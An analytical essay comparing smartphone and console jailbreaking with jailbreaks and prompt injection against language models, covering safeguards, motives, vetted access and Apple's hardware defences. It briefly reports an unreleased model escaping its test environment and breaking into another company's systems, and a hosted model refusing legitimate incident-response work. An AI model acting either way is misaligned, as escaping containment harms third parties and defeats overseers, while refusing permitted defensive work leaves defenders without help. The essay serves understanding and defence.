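# What the smartphone and console jailbreak arms races suggest for model safeguards

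## What is a jailbreak, on a device and on a language model?

A jailbreak is a way past restrictions that a company (the "vendor") has built into its own product. On a phone or games console, a jailbreak uses a flaw in the device to remove the vendor's software restrictions, so that the owner can run programs the vendor has not approved. On a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Owners have jailbroken iPhones since the summer of 2007, and users began jailbreaking ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022.

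In both cases, a vendor patches weaknesses while loosely organized outsiders look for new ones. The technical mechanisms differ a good deal, though, and most of the comparison that follows depends on those differences.

### How a locked phone enforces its rules

The iPhone is a convenient example because Apple publishes its start-up sequence in *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*. When the phone is turned on, the main processor runs the boot ROM, a small piece of code that the factory fixes in the chip and that no update can change. The boot ROM contains an Apple public key and uses it to check the digital signature on the next program, a bootloader called iBoot. A signature is a number that only the holder of Apple's matching private key can compute for a given piece of software, and changing one bit of the software makes the signature invalid. If the signature is valid, iBoot runs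 and makes the same check on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and what every other program may do. If iBoot fails its check, the phone enters a recovery mode and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings. The whole sequence depends on the boot ROM, which runs first and so can't be checked by an earlier program.

Code signing applies the same idea to apps, so the device runs only software that carries the vendor's approval. A sandbox then restricts the files and functions an approved app can reach. According to an O'Reilly handbook on iPhone hacking that covers models up to late 2008, an App Store app at the time could not take a picture without the user's permission or dial a number without notifying the user, and it generally could not keep running once the user switched away from it.

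According to the handbook, owners of the first iPhones could not write to the part of the storage that held the operating system, and the phone would not run programs stored anywhere else. A jailbreak removed both restrictions. The phone then behaved like a small Unix computer and could run homebrew (software that hobbyists write without the vendor's approval) and most existing open-source tools. The owner also lost some protection, because a sandbox restricts malicious programs as well as useful ones.

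Jailbreaking a phone is different from unlocking it from a carrier, though people often confuse the two. An iPhone has one processor for apps and another, the baseband, for the mobile network. The Apple Wiki's *iPhone Hacking Presentation* preserves notes from a July 2009 talk by George Hotz, who worked on some of the earliest iPhone hacks. He explained that jailbreaks target the apps processor and unlocks target the baseband. An unlocked phone accepts another carrier's SIM card but may otherwise be as restricted as before. US law also treats the two separately. Section 1201 of the copyright statute forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2021) has one exemption for connecting a device to a wireless network and another for making software applications work on it or removing them. According to a summary on the legal-news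 site Mondaq, the October 2024 rule keeps both exemptions.

Piracy means running a copy of a game or app without paying for it. A jailbreak can make piracy possible by removing the check that would have stopped an unapproved copy, but an owner can jailbreak a phone without pirating anything. People have also pirated apps without a jailbreak, by misusing the certificates that Apple issues to companies for their in-house apps.

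### Flaws that an update can fix, and flaws in the chip

A jailbreak needs an exploit, which is working code that uses a flaw (a vulnerability). How long the exploit lasts depends mainly on where the flaw is.

A vendor can correct most of a phone's software through updates, and an exploit stops working on every phone that installs the correction. O'Reilly's handbook already described "a game of cat-and-mouse" between Apple's patches and the users' cracks. It advised readers not to rush to install a new update, so that the hobbyists had time to catch up. Patching is weaker when owners can do this, because the fix reaches only those who accept it.

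A flaw in the boot ROM is much worse for the vendor. In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published an exploit for such a flaw in Apple's A5 to A11 chips, which are used in the iPhone 4S through the iPhone X. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for software vulnerabilities, concluded that no firmware update could repair it and that only replacing the device guaranteed immunity. However, an attacker needed physical access to the phone, a reboot undid the changes, and data behind the owner's passcode stayed protected. In June 2026, security researchers published a second boot ROM flaw, this one in the A12 and A13 chips. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) reports that the two flaws leave every iPhone from the 4S to the 11 permanently open to a jailbreak. Apple still supplies the iPhone 11 with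 current software. The A14 and later chips do not have the newer flaw, so people got the fix by buying a later phone.

### The restrictions on a language model

A developer first trains a language model on a large body of text to predict what comes next, then trains it on a smaller set of examples to shape its behavior. Some of those examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. Refusing is therefore a learned tendency of the same network that writes poems and code. The network has no equivalent of a device's signature check, which software either passes or fails.

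Developers therefore add other layers. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it scores as harmful. Account rules limit who may use a model and for what. The developer can also review past use for signs of misuse and ban the accounts responsible. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring as the layers around its model Claude Fable 5, and the term "safeguards" covers all of these.

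A model jailbreak leaves the model's parameters (the numbers that training produced) unchanged, so the next user meets the same safeguards. The jailbreaker ends up with a piece of text, or a way of conducting a conversation, that others can reuse until the developer blocks it. Prompt injection is a related problem in which a third party plants instructions in material that somebody else's model will read. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) is sometimes called jailbreaking too, but Anthropic does not count it as a cyber jailbreak and publishes its own system prompts.

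Jailbreaks vary enormously in what they open up. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful requests with one technique, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) treats it as the most concerning kind. The same document describes a milder sort still. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety, and a minor jailbreak gets into that margin without reaching anything dangerous. Headlines about a model having been "jailbroken" rarely distinguish among these. (Some researchers use "universal" for an attack that works on many different models, which is another matter.)

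Where the model runs also matters. A hosted model stays on servers its developer controls, and users reach it through an app or programming interface, so every request goes through the developer's classifiers and leaves a record. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them without the developer's monitoring. They can also choose whether to use classifiers, and can train the model further to remove its refusals. Such training changes the model itself and needs no clever input, so it seems closer to jailbreaking a phone than anything people do to a hosted chatbot.

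### How the word travelled

The iPhone's operating system descends from Unix, which has a command called chroot that makes one folder look like the top of the whole file system. A user confined this way cannot see anything outside the folder, and administrators called the arrangement a chroot jail. The first iPhone used one to limit a connected computer to a single folder of media files. Hobbyists got out of that folder 12 days after the phone went on sale on 29 June 2007, and The Next Web traces the term "jailbreak" to the phrase "escape from jail" in their chat channel. An early iPhone programming book, Safari Books Online's *Breaking Into and Setting Up the iPhone*, uses "jailbreaking" in this literal sense.

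The literal sense did not last long. The dictionary entry for *jailbreak* from A Way with Words, a radio programme about language, cites a blog post by Erica Sadun from 8 October 2007, in which the purpose of the jailbreak is already to run third-party apps. From there the word spread to consoles, and fifteen years later to chatbots. In February 2023 Vice wrote that users were trying to jailbreak ChatGPT "like you would an iPhone". It described "something like an arms race", in which users produced a new method each time OpenAI, its developer, blocked one.

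*Stop calling it “jailbreaking” ChatGPT*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects to using the word for language models because it implies a true character locked up behind a false one. The post argues that a model can produce any kind of text that resembles its training data, and that safety training only makes one careful persona much more likely than the rest. On this view, a jailbreak moves the conversation to a different persona that is no truer than the first. One commenter replied that people had meant the word in its phone sense all along, and that this sense fits.

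The commenter seems right about everyday use. But the objection rests on a real difference between the two locks, at least for refusal training. A phone has a boundary between inside and outside, which a trained tendency to refuse lacks. The objection is weaker for classifiers, which are separate from the model and do act as a gate, though they make errors.

### Four points of comparison

The owner of a phone or console has physical possession of it, and can take it apart, keep it offline, refuse updates and probe it for years without the vendor knowing. The developer of a hosted model can see every jailbreak attempt, at least in principle, and can change the safeguards for all users at once. Developers who release a model's weights lose both advantages and cannot recall the model.

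*What the lock protects.* Device locks protect the vendor's control over software and sales, the copyrights of game and app makers, and the owner's own security. Model safeguards mostly protect people outside the conversation. Anthropic's list of uses to block in Fable 5 includes ransomware and the sabotage of power and water systems. The value of what a lock holds back can also fall over time. Anthropic grades a jailbreak partly by how far it takes an attacker beyond tools already available, so an output that was alarming when only one model could produce it may no longer be a concern once every scanner can produce it.

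Early iPhone owners who jailbroke their phones wanted apps, features and a choice of carrier. The chatbot jailbreakers whom Fortune (2023) described were anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors, and one of them told Vice he wanted to expose what he saw as political bias in ChatGPT. Their motives overlap with those of hobbyists who jailbreak devices. A criminal who wants help with an attack is a different kind of adversary, and the number of such criminals matters more than the total number of people attempting jailbreaks.

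Correcting a software flaw in a phone takes engineering time but usually has no downside for honest users, while a flaw in the boot ROM can be fixed only in the next generation of hardware. Models have no equivalent of the boot ROM, and a developer can retrain a classifier in weeks. The drawback is false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a classifier that stopped one reported technique in over 99% of cases, but said it would also flag more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic adds in a footnote that software vulnerabilities are generally more straightforward to find and patch than jailbreaks of language models.

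### The cat-and-mouse argument

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety training repeats the cat-and-mouse game of computer security, because developers patch each attack individually and many similar attacks remain. Three of its six analogies bear directly on jailbreaks.

One is with memory corruption. Programs in older languages such as C do not reliably keep the data a user supplies apart from the instructions the machine runs, so an attacker can supply data that ends up in control. A language model receives its developer's instructions and the user's text as one string, with no strict boundary between them. Memory errors still make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year, after decades of work on defences. The second analogy concerns cost. A defender cannot stay ahead when a new attack needs far fewer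 resources than a new defence, and Williams-King and colleagues point to a comparison of nine attacks and four defences that found the defences "generally ineffective". The third is with internet routing, whose designers did not plan for security, so that others had to add it afterwards and left gaps. Safety training likewise comes after the model has learned nearly everything else. (The other three analogies deal with AI systems that game their objectives, behave differently under test, or fail catastrophically.)

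From this they predict that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt more principled defences, meaning systems designed for security from the start, ideally with mathematical guarantees. They also predict that keeping long-run control of models will be hard, but this has little to do with jailbreaks.

Since the first prediction was made, Anthropic has found that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Those classifiers are a retrofit without guarantees, so the result counts against the view that retrofits barely slow attackers down. It doesn't refute the prediction outright, because roughly one attempt in 23 still succeeds, and somebody who can retry easily may need only one success. Whether the prediction holds depends heavily on what "winning" means, which Williams-King and colleagues do not specify.

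More generally, the same analogy can support opposite forecasts, depending on which part of its history one picks. With memory corruption, attackers never ran out of flaws in C programs, but that class of flaw largely went away in languages such as Rust, which rule out most memory errors by design. The history of C cannot show which precedent suits language models. None of the six analogies comes from phones or consoles, where the contests have run long enough to show some outcomes, but the same caution applies there. If signature checks anchored in unchangeable hardware were a major reason iPhone jailbreaks became hard, that success is a poor guide to trained refusals, which have no such anchor. A pattern from the device contests is a hypothesis about models, and how much weight it deserves depends on the evidence that the same cause is at work in both.

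## Who breaks the restrictions, and what do they want?

A vendor can sometimes remove a reason for breaking a restriction without strengthening it, so motive is a sensible place to start comparing devices with models.

### What the first iPhone lacked

The 2007 iPhone ran only Apple's own programs. It had no app store or games, the owner couldn't set a wallpaper, and in the US it came tied to the carrier AT&T. In Vice's *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking*, the software engineer Jay Freeman recalls that all other phones had a copy of Snake or Hangman.

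George Hotz, then 17, wanted an iPhone that worked on other networks. He spent 500 hours on it, with help from others online, and in August 2007 posted a video of an iPhone making a call with a T-Mobile SIM card. This was a carrier unlock rather than a jailbreak. David Wang, a student who couldn't afford an iPhone, wanted to make calls over the web on the cheaper iPod Touch and thought he might have to hack it to do so. His jailbreaking instructions for Windows users had 74 steps, but they still set off a frenzy.

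In February 2008, before Apple had an app store, Freeman released Cydia, a store for jailbroken phones. Users could download apps, games and "tweaks" that Apple would not have allowed, such as a redesigned home screen or a way to make calls without AT&T. By August 2009, Freeman put the number of users at about 4 million, roughly a tenth of everyone who had bought an iPhone or iPod Touch.

The people who wrote the jailbreaks had other reasons. Freeman told a newspaper in 2011 that the point was "to fight against the corporate overlord". A former Apple employee remembered young people with a lot of free time who did it for fun, the challenge and the companionship. Money played a small part, since the iPhone Dev Team, which Wang joined, lived on donations and outside jobs. Wang confirmed to Vice that one of the team's core members, known as bushing, had been working for Apple all along.

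Apple could satisfy most of the users without giving up anything it cared about. It opened the App Store in 2008 and later copied many of the best tweaks, which removed much of the reason to jailbreak.

### Hobbyists and pirates

Console owners have a stronger motive for piracy than phone owners, because games are expensive. People have long disputed whether that motive drove the hacking. *Playstation 3 Hacking*, a 2010 post on the blog pagetable.com, takes the hobbyists' side and supports it with a table that the blogger first showed in 2007 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference. A group called fail0verflow presented an updated version at the 2010 congress (bushing, marcan and colleagues, *Console Hacking 2010*).

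In the table, "hypervisor" refers to a layer of software beneath the operating system that limits what the operating system can do. "eFuses" are one-way switches in a chip, which a vendor can use to stop owners from going back to an older, less secure version of the software.

| Device | Year listed | Protections | Time to first hack | Hacked for | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | not given | not given | piracy | none |
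| dbox2 (pay-TV receiver) | 2000 | signed kernel | 3 months | Linux | pay-TV decoding |
| GameCube | 2001 | encrypted start-up | 12 months | homebrew | piracy |
| Xbox | 2001 | encrypted and signed start-up, signed programs | 4 months | Linux, homebrew | piracy |
| iPod | 2001 | checksum | under 12 months | Linux | none |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | signed and encrypted programs | 6 months | homebrew | piracy |
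| PSP | 2004 | signed start-up and programs | 2 months | homebrew | piracy |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | encrypted and signed start-up and programs, encrypted memory, hypervisor, eFuses | 12 months | Linux, homebrew | leaked keys |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | encrypted and signed start-up and programs, hypervisor, eFuses, isolated processor core | "not yet" in 2007; 4 years in 2010 | homebrew, piracy | piracy |
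| Wii | 2006 | encrypted start-up | 1 month | Linux | piracy |
| Apple TV | 2007 | signed bootloader | 2 weeks | Linux | piracy |
| iPhone | 2007 | signed and encrypted start-up and programs | 11 days | homebrew, carrier unlocking | piracy |
| iPad | 2010 | signed and encrypted start-up and programs | 1 day | homebrew | piracy |

The blogger concludes that better-protected devices generally lasted longer. The GameCube was an exception because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox. The blogger also concludes that people who wanted to run Linux (a free operating system) or their own programs did the skilled work, and that piracy followed because the lock they broke had also been preventing it.

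The second conclusion goes too far as stated. The blogger writes that nobody made any of the hacks in the table to run copied games, yet the PlayStation 2 row lists piracy as the motive, and the blogger calls piracy a key motive for the first working PlayStation 3 hack. The Xbox 360 row also omits a 2006 disc drive hack made to play copied discs. A commenter named Felix, apparently the Xbox 360 hacker Felix Domke, defended the omission by saying that the drive hack was separate from the one that let owners run their own code. The distinction is reasonable, but using it to choose the table's entries partly assumes the blogger's thesis, because it excludes hacks that only play copied games.

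Stated motives are also hard to trust. A hacker who claims to want homebrew gets better publicity than one who admits wanting free games, and perhaps gets some protection in court. One anonymous commenter who claimed to have written a console hack said he had made it for piracy and added anti-piracy features only to cover himself.

The narrower claim that pirates depended heavily on work by people who weren't pirates holds up better. In *Console Hacking 2015*, fail0verflow looked back on its own releases. On the Wii, it had built much of the homebrew scene, and pirates had been "riding on the coattails" of that work since early on. On the PlayStation 3, it released its exploits and left the rest to others, and practically the only people who used them wanted piracy. On the Wii U, it held its exploits back and asked for help with Linux first. Nobody with the right experience came forward,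 other people released exploits, and piracy soon became one of the main uses of those exploits.

The group therefore planned to publish its Linux support for the PlayStation 4 and keep the exploits to itself. Linux is useless for running copied PlayStation games, so the group hoped to draw skilled people away from the research that pirates needed. It was also sure that others would release exploits anyway.

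Few console owners were hobbyists. Bushing and colleagues counted about a million users of the Wii's Homebrew Channel, a program for launching unofficial software, against 73 million consoles sold, or roughly one owner in 70. A vendor who looked only at customer demand could easily have ignored hobbyists.

### Did Linux protect the PlayStation 3?

Sony at first accommodated hobbyists. It sold the PlayStation 3 with a feature called OtherOS that let any owner install Linux, and it sponsored work to adapt Linux to the console. The hypervisor blocked Linux from using some of the hardware, but hobbyists could run what they liked within those limits. Sony later withdrew the feature, and by the end of 2010 the console's security had collapsed. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*, the hacking group fail0verflow said the console had gone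 unbroken for so long only because it allowed Linux.

The order of events matters here, because Sony withdrew the feature in two steps:

- September 2009: Sony releases a slimmer PlayStation 3 without OtherOS. Older consoles keep it.
- January 2010: George Hotz, by now well known for his iPhone work, announces that he has broken into the hypervisor.
- April 2010: A software update removes OtherOS from the older consoles too. Owners who refuse the update lose the online features.
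- August 2010: A company announces PSJailbreak, a USB device that lets the console run copied games and homebrew.
- December 2010: fail0verflow presents a far deeper break, which Sony could hardly repair.

The April removal of OtherOS can't have motivated Hotz, because he had announced his break three months earlier. The slim model could have, and *Playstation 3 Hacking* gives it as his reason. Commenters disagreed. One wrote that Hotz attacked the console because nobody had yet managed to break it. Another wrote that he used OtherOS to get in, and that Sony then removed it to stop others from doing the same. If the second commenter is right, OtherOS gave attackers a way in as well as reducing their interest in attacking. Hotz's break did not by itself lead to a working hack of the console's security.

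PSJailbreak does not fit fail0verflow's explanation well. It was a commercial product aimed largely at people who wanted copied games and would not have been satisfied with Linux. It also appeared only four months after the April update, and one commenter doubted that anybody could develop and manufacture such a device so quickly. The removal of Linux support better explains fail0verflow's own work, and the group cited it as a motive. By then some owners had brought a class action against Sony over the loss of an advertised feature, and Amazon had reportedly given some buyers partial refunds.

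The Xbox 360 fell in 12 months despite a list of protections comparable to the PlayStation 3's, which is evidence against the rival explanation that the PlayStation 3 lasted longer because its design was stronger. The Xbox 360 even had encrypted memory, which the table does not credit to the PlayStation 3. The rival explanation does have some support, since the PlayStation 3's list is among the longest in the table and the blogger's first conclusion is that devices with such lists last longer. But Bushing and colleagues also compared the two consoles. Their slides go from "4 years" to a second figure for the PlayStation 3, counted from when Sony closed the console to Linux, and that figure is 12 months, the same as the Xbox 360's.

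The final break also counts against the strong-design explanation. It exploited a basic mistake in how Sony used random numbers, and such a mistake is more likely to survive for years if few capable people are looking for it. Those who did look may also have lacked the access they needed to see it, access that the breaks earlier in 2010 could have given them.

OtherOS probably delayed the PS3's jailbreak, perhaps by a long time, by keeping a small number of skilled people content. But the claim that the console stayed secure "only because it allowed Linux" is much too strong to rest on a single console, especially when the people making it wanted Linux back. When fail0verflow restored Linux, it found little interest beyond those who had already been using OtherOS, so the argument depends on a few experts rather than on broad demand.

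### Why people attack language models

The evidence on motive is better for models, because researchers have asked people why they do it. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The researchers started with the most active people in online discussions and asked each for further names. The interviewees included professors, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses), an artist and a person who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

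Most were "intrinsically" motivated, meaning they did it for its own sake and in their own time. Many were curious about what a model would do, and could spend an hour or two on a question they had not meant to pursue. Most found it fun, and one asked, "Does it need a purpose?" Many also worried about the technology. One wanted to show the public that OpenAI did not have its models under control, and another wanted developers to know that they shouldn't build some applications, because an attacker could subvert them with text alone.

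Others had external motives. Some tested models for a living or hoped to be hired to do so, and many enjoyed the credit that a good example earned on social media. Inie and colleagues sort the interviewees' goals separately from their motives, into playing games (getting the model to produce something forbidden or absurd), making content to share, and finding risks.

The interviewees sound a lot like the iPhone Dev Team, but several needed no background in computing because they wrote their attacks in ordinary English. One set the games as a challenge for friends and family.

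The sample is limited to people who shared their work openly and said they meant no harm, and a criminal would be unlikely to admit otherwise. Nearly all were men; the researchers approached twelve people who weren't, and four agreed to talk. The researchers chose not to count how many people held each motive because they wanted to map the range of motives.

In mid-2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). About a quarter had tried to make the chatbot produce something it had refused. Of the roughly 350 who reported meeting a refusal, about two thirds had tried to get past it. They were about equally likely to cite entertainment, testing the limits and wanting specific information, and many gave more than one reason.

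Those figures count everyone who persisted after a refusal, whether or not it worked, so they are weak evidence of how many people can jailbreak a model. They do show how ordinary the impulse to try is. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another persisted because the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Neither wanted anything a developer would need to withhold, and Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would often be a better description than jailbreaking.

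Some jailbreakers do object to the restrictions themselves. The best known is probably the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, who publishes jailbreaks for new models and, as the alias suggests, aims to free them. That aim is similar to Freeman's fight against the corporate overlord. But Freeman's followers were claiming control over phones they had bought, and the user of a hosted model owns nothing comparable.

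Money has become a more serious motive than it was for the early iPhone hackers. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for the large AI developers, runs a public contest site called Arena. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes a competition that began in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The competition focused on prompt injection rather than jailbreaks in the strict sense. Strong entrants can also earn certificates and an invitation to work on real-world tests. The community has about 15,000 members, and the best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne.

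Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to do this has since shrunk. Contestants now attack agents that browse the web and use tools, which takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot did. Fredrikson's company supplies the contestants, so he has an interest in making them sound scarce, but the change he describes is plausible.

### Defenders on the wrong side of the safeguard

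Security professionals have a more practical complaint. They take malware apart and study how exploits work, and a safety classifier can easily mistake that for an attack. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for the security company Cisco Talos, describes what happened after an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff asked their usual hosted model to help investigate, and it refused. They lost time during the incident by having to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

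Hugging Face could switch because running such models is its business. Bianco argues that most organisations couldn't, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse instead of jailbreaking one. Cisco sells security products, and one incident isn't enough to establish how often refusals do real damage. Still, the example is hard to dismiss, because these were the people a cyber safeguard is meant to protect.

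The obvious remedy is vetted access, in which the developer checks who is asking and relaxes the safeguards for those it approves. OpenAI divided its vetted-access programme, Daybreak, into two tiers in August 2026 (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Its Most Permissive Cybersecurity Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Blue tier offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. The Red tier adds models trained specifically for security research, including authorised development of working exploits.

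OpenAI tested how often its models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. The standard model completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% when used through the Blue tier, and the specialised Red model completed 95.0%. So approval for the Blue tier makes almost no difference to this kind of work. The tier may still help with the investigative tasks it was designed for, which the test left out. Hugging Face's request was probably one of those.

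OpenAI has since extended the idea. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who defend essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November, introduces a newer model trained to stay within the scope a researcher sets. This adds a limit on what approved users can do to the earlier emphasis on who they are.

### Which demands can a vendor meet?

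Vetted access and OtherOS both give outsiders a legitimate way to get something they would otherwise break in for, but they control the risk differently. OtherOS let any PlayStation 3 owner run Linux without asking for permission. Sony could allow this because the hypervisor separated Linux from the games, so hobbyists got a working computer and the copy protection stayed in place. OpenAI has no equivalent technical separation, because a defender who wants a working exploit needs the same thing the safeguard is meant to keep from attackers. It has to rely on identity checks, monitoring and the user's good faith.

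A vetted programme therefore reaches fewer people. It suits a bank's security team, but does much less for a student with no employer to vouch for them, or for a company that has not applied before it is attacked. But a developer who catches an approved user misbehaving can close that one account, whereas Sony responded to its OtherOS problem by removing the feature for everyone, which gave its most capable customers a grievance.

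Other demands are easier to meet. The novelist with the gory scene needs a more accurate safeguard, not special access. People who enjoy the challenge can have a contest with prizes and public credit, though that may not satisfy someone who enjoys beating the real product.

Keeping skilled jailbreakers happy gives a developer more safety when there are few of them. OtherOS could help Sony because very few people could break a PlayStation 3, and pirates relied on their work. In early 2023, when somebody with no technical training could jailbreak a chatbot in an afternoon, keeping a few experts happy would have achieved little. If Fredrikson is right that jailbreaking now takes more skill, the approach that may have worked for Sony is more promising for models than it was then.

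No vendor can satisfy everyone. Sony could lower its prices, but it couldn't let people copy games for free and still sell them. A model developer has even less room to compromise with someone who wants help hurting other people, because giving that help is itself the harm. People who believe on principle that a model should answer everyone without checks are also hard to satisfy, because they won't accept vetting as a compromise. An open-weight model may give them what they want, but the developer of a restricted model can't do so without giving up the restriction.

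## How did Apple make the iPhone hard to jailbreak?

The App Store took away many owners' reasons for jailbreaking but did not fix the flaws that made it possible. At first Apple fixed whichever flaws a public jailbreak had used. Over the following decade it increasingly changed the phone itself, so that a hacker who found a new flaw could do less with it.

### Patching after each release

In iDownloadBlog's *Why iPhone jailbreaks aren’t released as frequently as they once were*, a long-time jailbreaker recalls that each new version of iOS restarted the cat-and-mouse game between jailbreaks and patches.

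The evasi0n jailbreak comes from the busiest years of that cycle. A four-person team called the evad3rs released it on 4 February 2013 for iOS 6, and people downloaded it more than seven million times in four days. It combined six exploits and was "untethered", meaning the phone stayed jailbroken after a restart without help from a computer. Apple fixed four of the six flaws on 18 March, in iOS 6.1.3.

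Apple released a fix 42 days after the jailbreak came out. The seven million downloads took place in about the first four days, so even a patch after one week would have been too late for much of the demand. Downloads aren't the same as jailbroken phones, but nobody published a better figure. Owners who didn't install the update could keep their jailbreak indefinitely.

Apple did not need to fix all six flaws, because a jailbreak that depends on several flaws in sequence fails when any one of them is fixed. But the evad3rs started again, and on 22 December 2013, 279 days after the iOS 6.1.3 patch, they released evasi0n7 for iOS 7. Over several test versions of iOS 7.1, Apple removed the flaws that evasi0n7 used, while other hackers checked those versions and reported on Twitter what still worked.

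### No way back to an old version

A patch does little to prevent jailbreaking if the owner can undo it by reinstalling an older version of iOS. Apple prevents this by requiring its signature to install any version, and it stops signing old versions after replacing them. iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* therefore warns that downgrading is typically impossible. Apple's stated reason, according to a text on the site of the reseller MBS Direct, is to stop an attacker from stealing the owner's data by returning a device to a version with a known weakness.

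Signing made every patch permanent for anyone who installed it, though it removed no flaws itself. Jailbreakers could still refuse to update, which iDownloadBlog says became standard advice around iOS 11. This was hard to keep up because some apps require a newer version of iOS, and a new phone may come with one. Restoring a phone was also risky, because the owner usually had to install the current version. In iDownloadBlog's *jailbreaking iPhones is officially a thing of the past*, the writer recalls that many people lost their jailbreak when one faulty add-on forced them to restore, and then lost interest in jailbreaking.

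People who stayed on an exact old version to keep a jailbreak also went without security fixes. Apple patches some older versions as well as the newest, so an owner can often stay secure without taking every new feature. In October 2026, for example, it released iOS 26.7.2 and 18.7.11 alongside iOS 27.2. Someone keeping a jailbreak this way has to decline all of these updates.

Even refusing updates may not always preserve an exploit. *Jailbreak iOS 27* (Martin, 2026) reports a claim by a developer called johnny that Apple closed off a promising iOS 27 exploit from its own servers. If this one developer's account is right, Apple can sometimes change the defence for everyone without asking users to install anything, as the developer of a hosted model does routinely.

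### A sealed system

Older jailbreaks changed the operating system's files. One of them, evasi0n, survived a restart because those changes stayed on the phone. Modern versions of iOS keep the system files on a sealed, read-only part of the storage. The seal is a cryptographic value computed from the contents, so it no longer matches if any system file is changed.

From iOS 15 onwards, jailbreakers worked around the seal by leaving the system files unchanged. TechSpot describes this "rootless" design in Dopamine, the main jailbreak for recent iPhones, which keeps its files and add-ons in a separate location. Developers had to adapt their add-ons to the new layout, and many users felt the jailbreak was incomplete. But the design also made the phone harder to ruin, because users could no longer delete a system file by accident.

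Restarting the phone undoes the Dopamine jailbreak, and the owner has to open the Dopamine app to jailbreak it again. The seal isn't the only reason, because iClarified dates the first jailbreaks of this type to between iOS 8 and iOS 10, well before rootless jailbreaks became normal.

### Defences that assume the kernel has fallen

The kernel decides what every other program may do, so jailbreakers traditionally altered its code in memory. Apple's *Operating system integrity* describes a series of hardware defences against this and related attacks.

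Kernel Integrity Protection protects the kernel's code from changes. Once the kernel has started, the chip's memory controller blocks all writes to the memory region that holds this code, and the hardware locks that setting until the next restart. An attacker could still try to alter the kernel's data, which lies outside the protected region.

Pointer authentication, which Apple introduced with the A12 chip in 2018, doesn't stop attackers from corrupting memory but makes it harder for them to gain control of a program that way. A pointer is a number that gives the location of something in memory, such as the next instruction to run. An attacker who can overwrite pointers can make a program run its own instructions in a harmful order. The A12 puts a short cryptographic signature in the unused part of a pointer and checks it before the pointer is used. If the signature is wrong, the program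 stops. Apple later acknowledged that the first version leaked timing information that could reveal a valid signature.

The Page Protection Layer is meant to protect apps' code even after an attacker controls the kernel. Only this small component can change the memory that contains the code, so the attacker still can't alter an app after the phone has checked its signature. On A15 and later chips, Apple replaced the layer with two components. The Secure Page Table Monitor has more authority than the kernel and guards the tables that control access to memory. The Trusted Execution Monitor has less authority and applies the rules about which code may run. Apple separated them so that an attacker who breaks the Trusted Execution Monitor does not automatically get past the Secure Page Table Monitor.

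As a result, hobbyists needed a kernel exploit, a way past pointer authentication and a way past the Page Protection Layer, all for the same version of iOS. Long chains of exploits weren't new, since evasi0n had used six, but a kernel exploit no longer got hobbyists most of the way to a jailbreak.

iOS 16 shows how much this mattered. A kernel exploit was public and willing developers were available, but according to iDownloadBlog they could not build a full jailbreak without a way past the Page Protection Layer. They made do with tools for customizing parts of the phone. The missing piece arrived when the security company Kaspersky published its findings on Operation Triangulation, a spyware campaign against iPhones. The developer Lars Fröder and others then produced Dopamine 2.

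The iOS 16 case is better evidence for the hardware defences than a general decline in jailbreaks would be. A decline could also have come about because Apple was hiring prominent jailbreakers and paying others to report flaws, or because users were losing interest. In the iOS 16 case, people who wanted to build a jailbreak already had a large part of one and still had to wait. The wait ended because of work done for spies, which most hobbyists could hardly have afforded. The hacker Luca Todesco had already said that "Apple is seriously winning" at the Hexacon security conference in October 2022.

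### checkm8, the flaw Apple had to outlast

Many jailbreakers were unaffected by these defences for years because they had checkm8, an exploit that axi0mX published on 27 September 2019 for a boot ROM flaw that no update could fix. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) describes it as the first public exploit of its kind since George Hotz's limera1n in 2010, with hundreds of millions of devices affected.

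Apple's newer A12 and A13 chips did not have the flaw, but the iPhone 8 did, and Apple was still selling it, as the security company Trail of Bits pointed out on the day of publication. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) urged journalists, activists and politicians to switch to a phone with an A12 or later chip.

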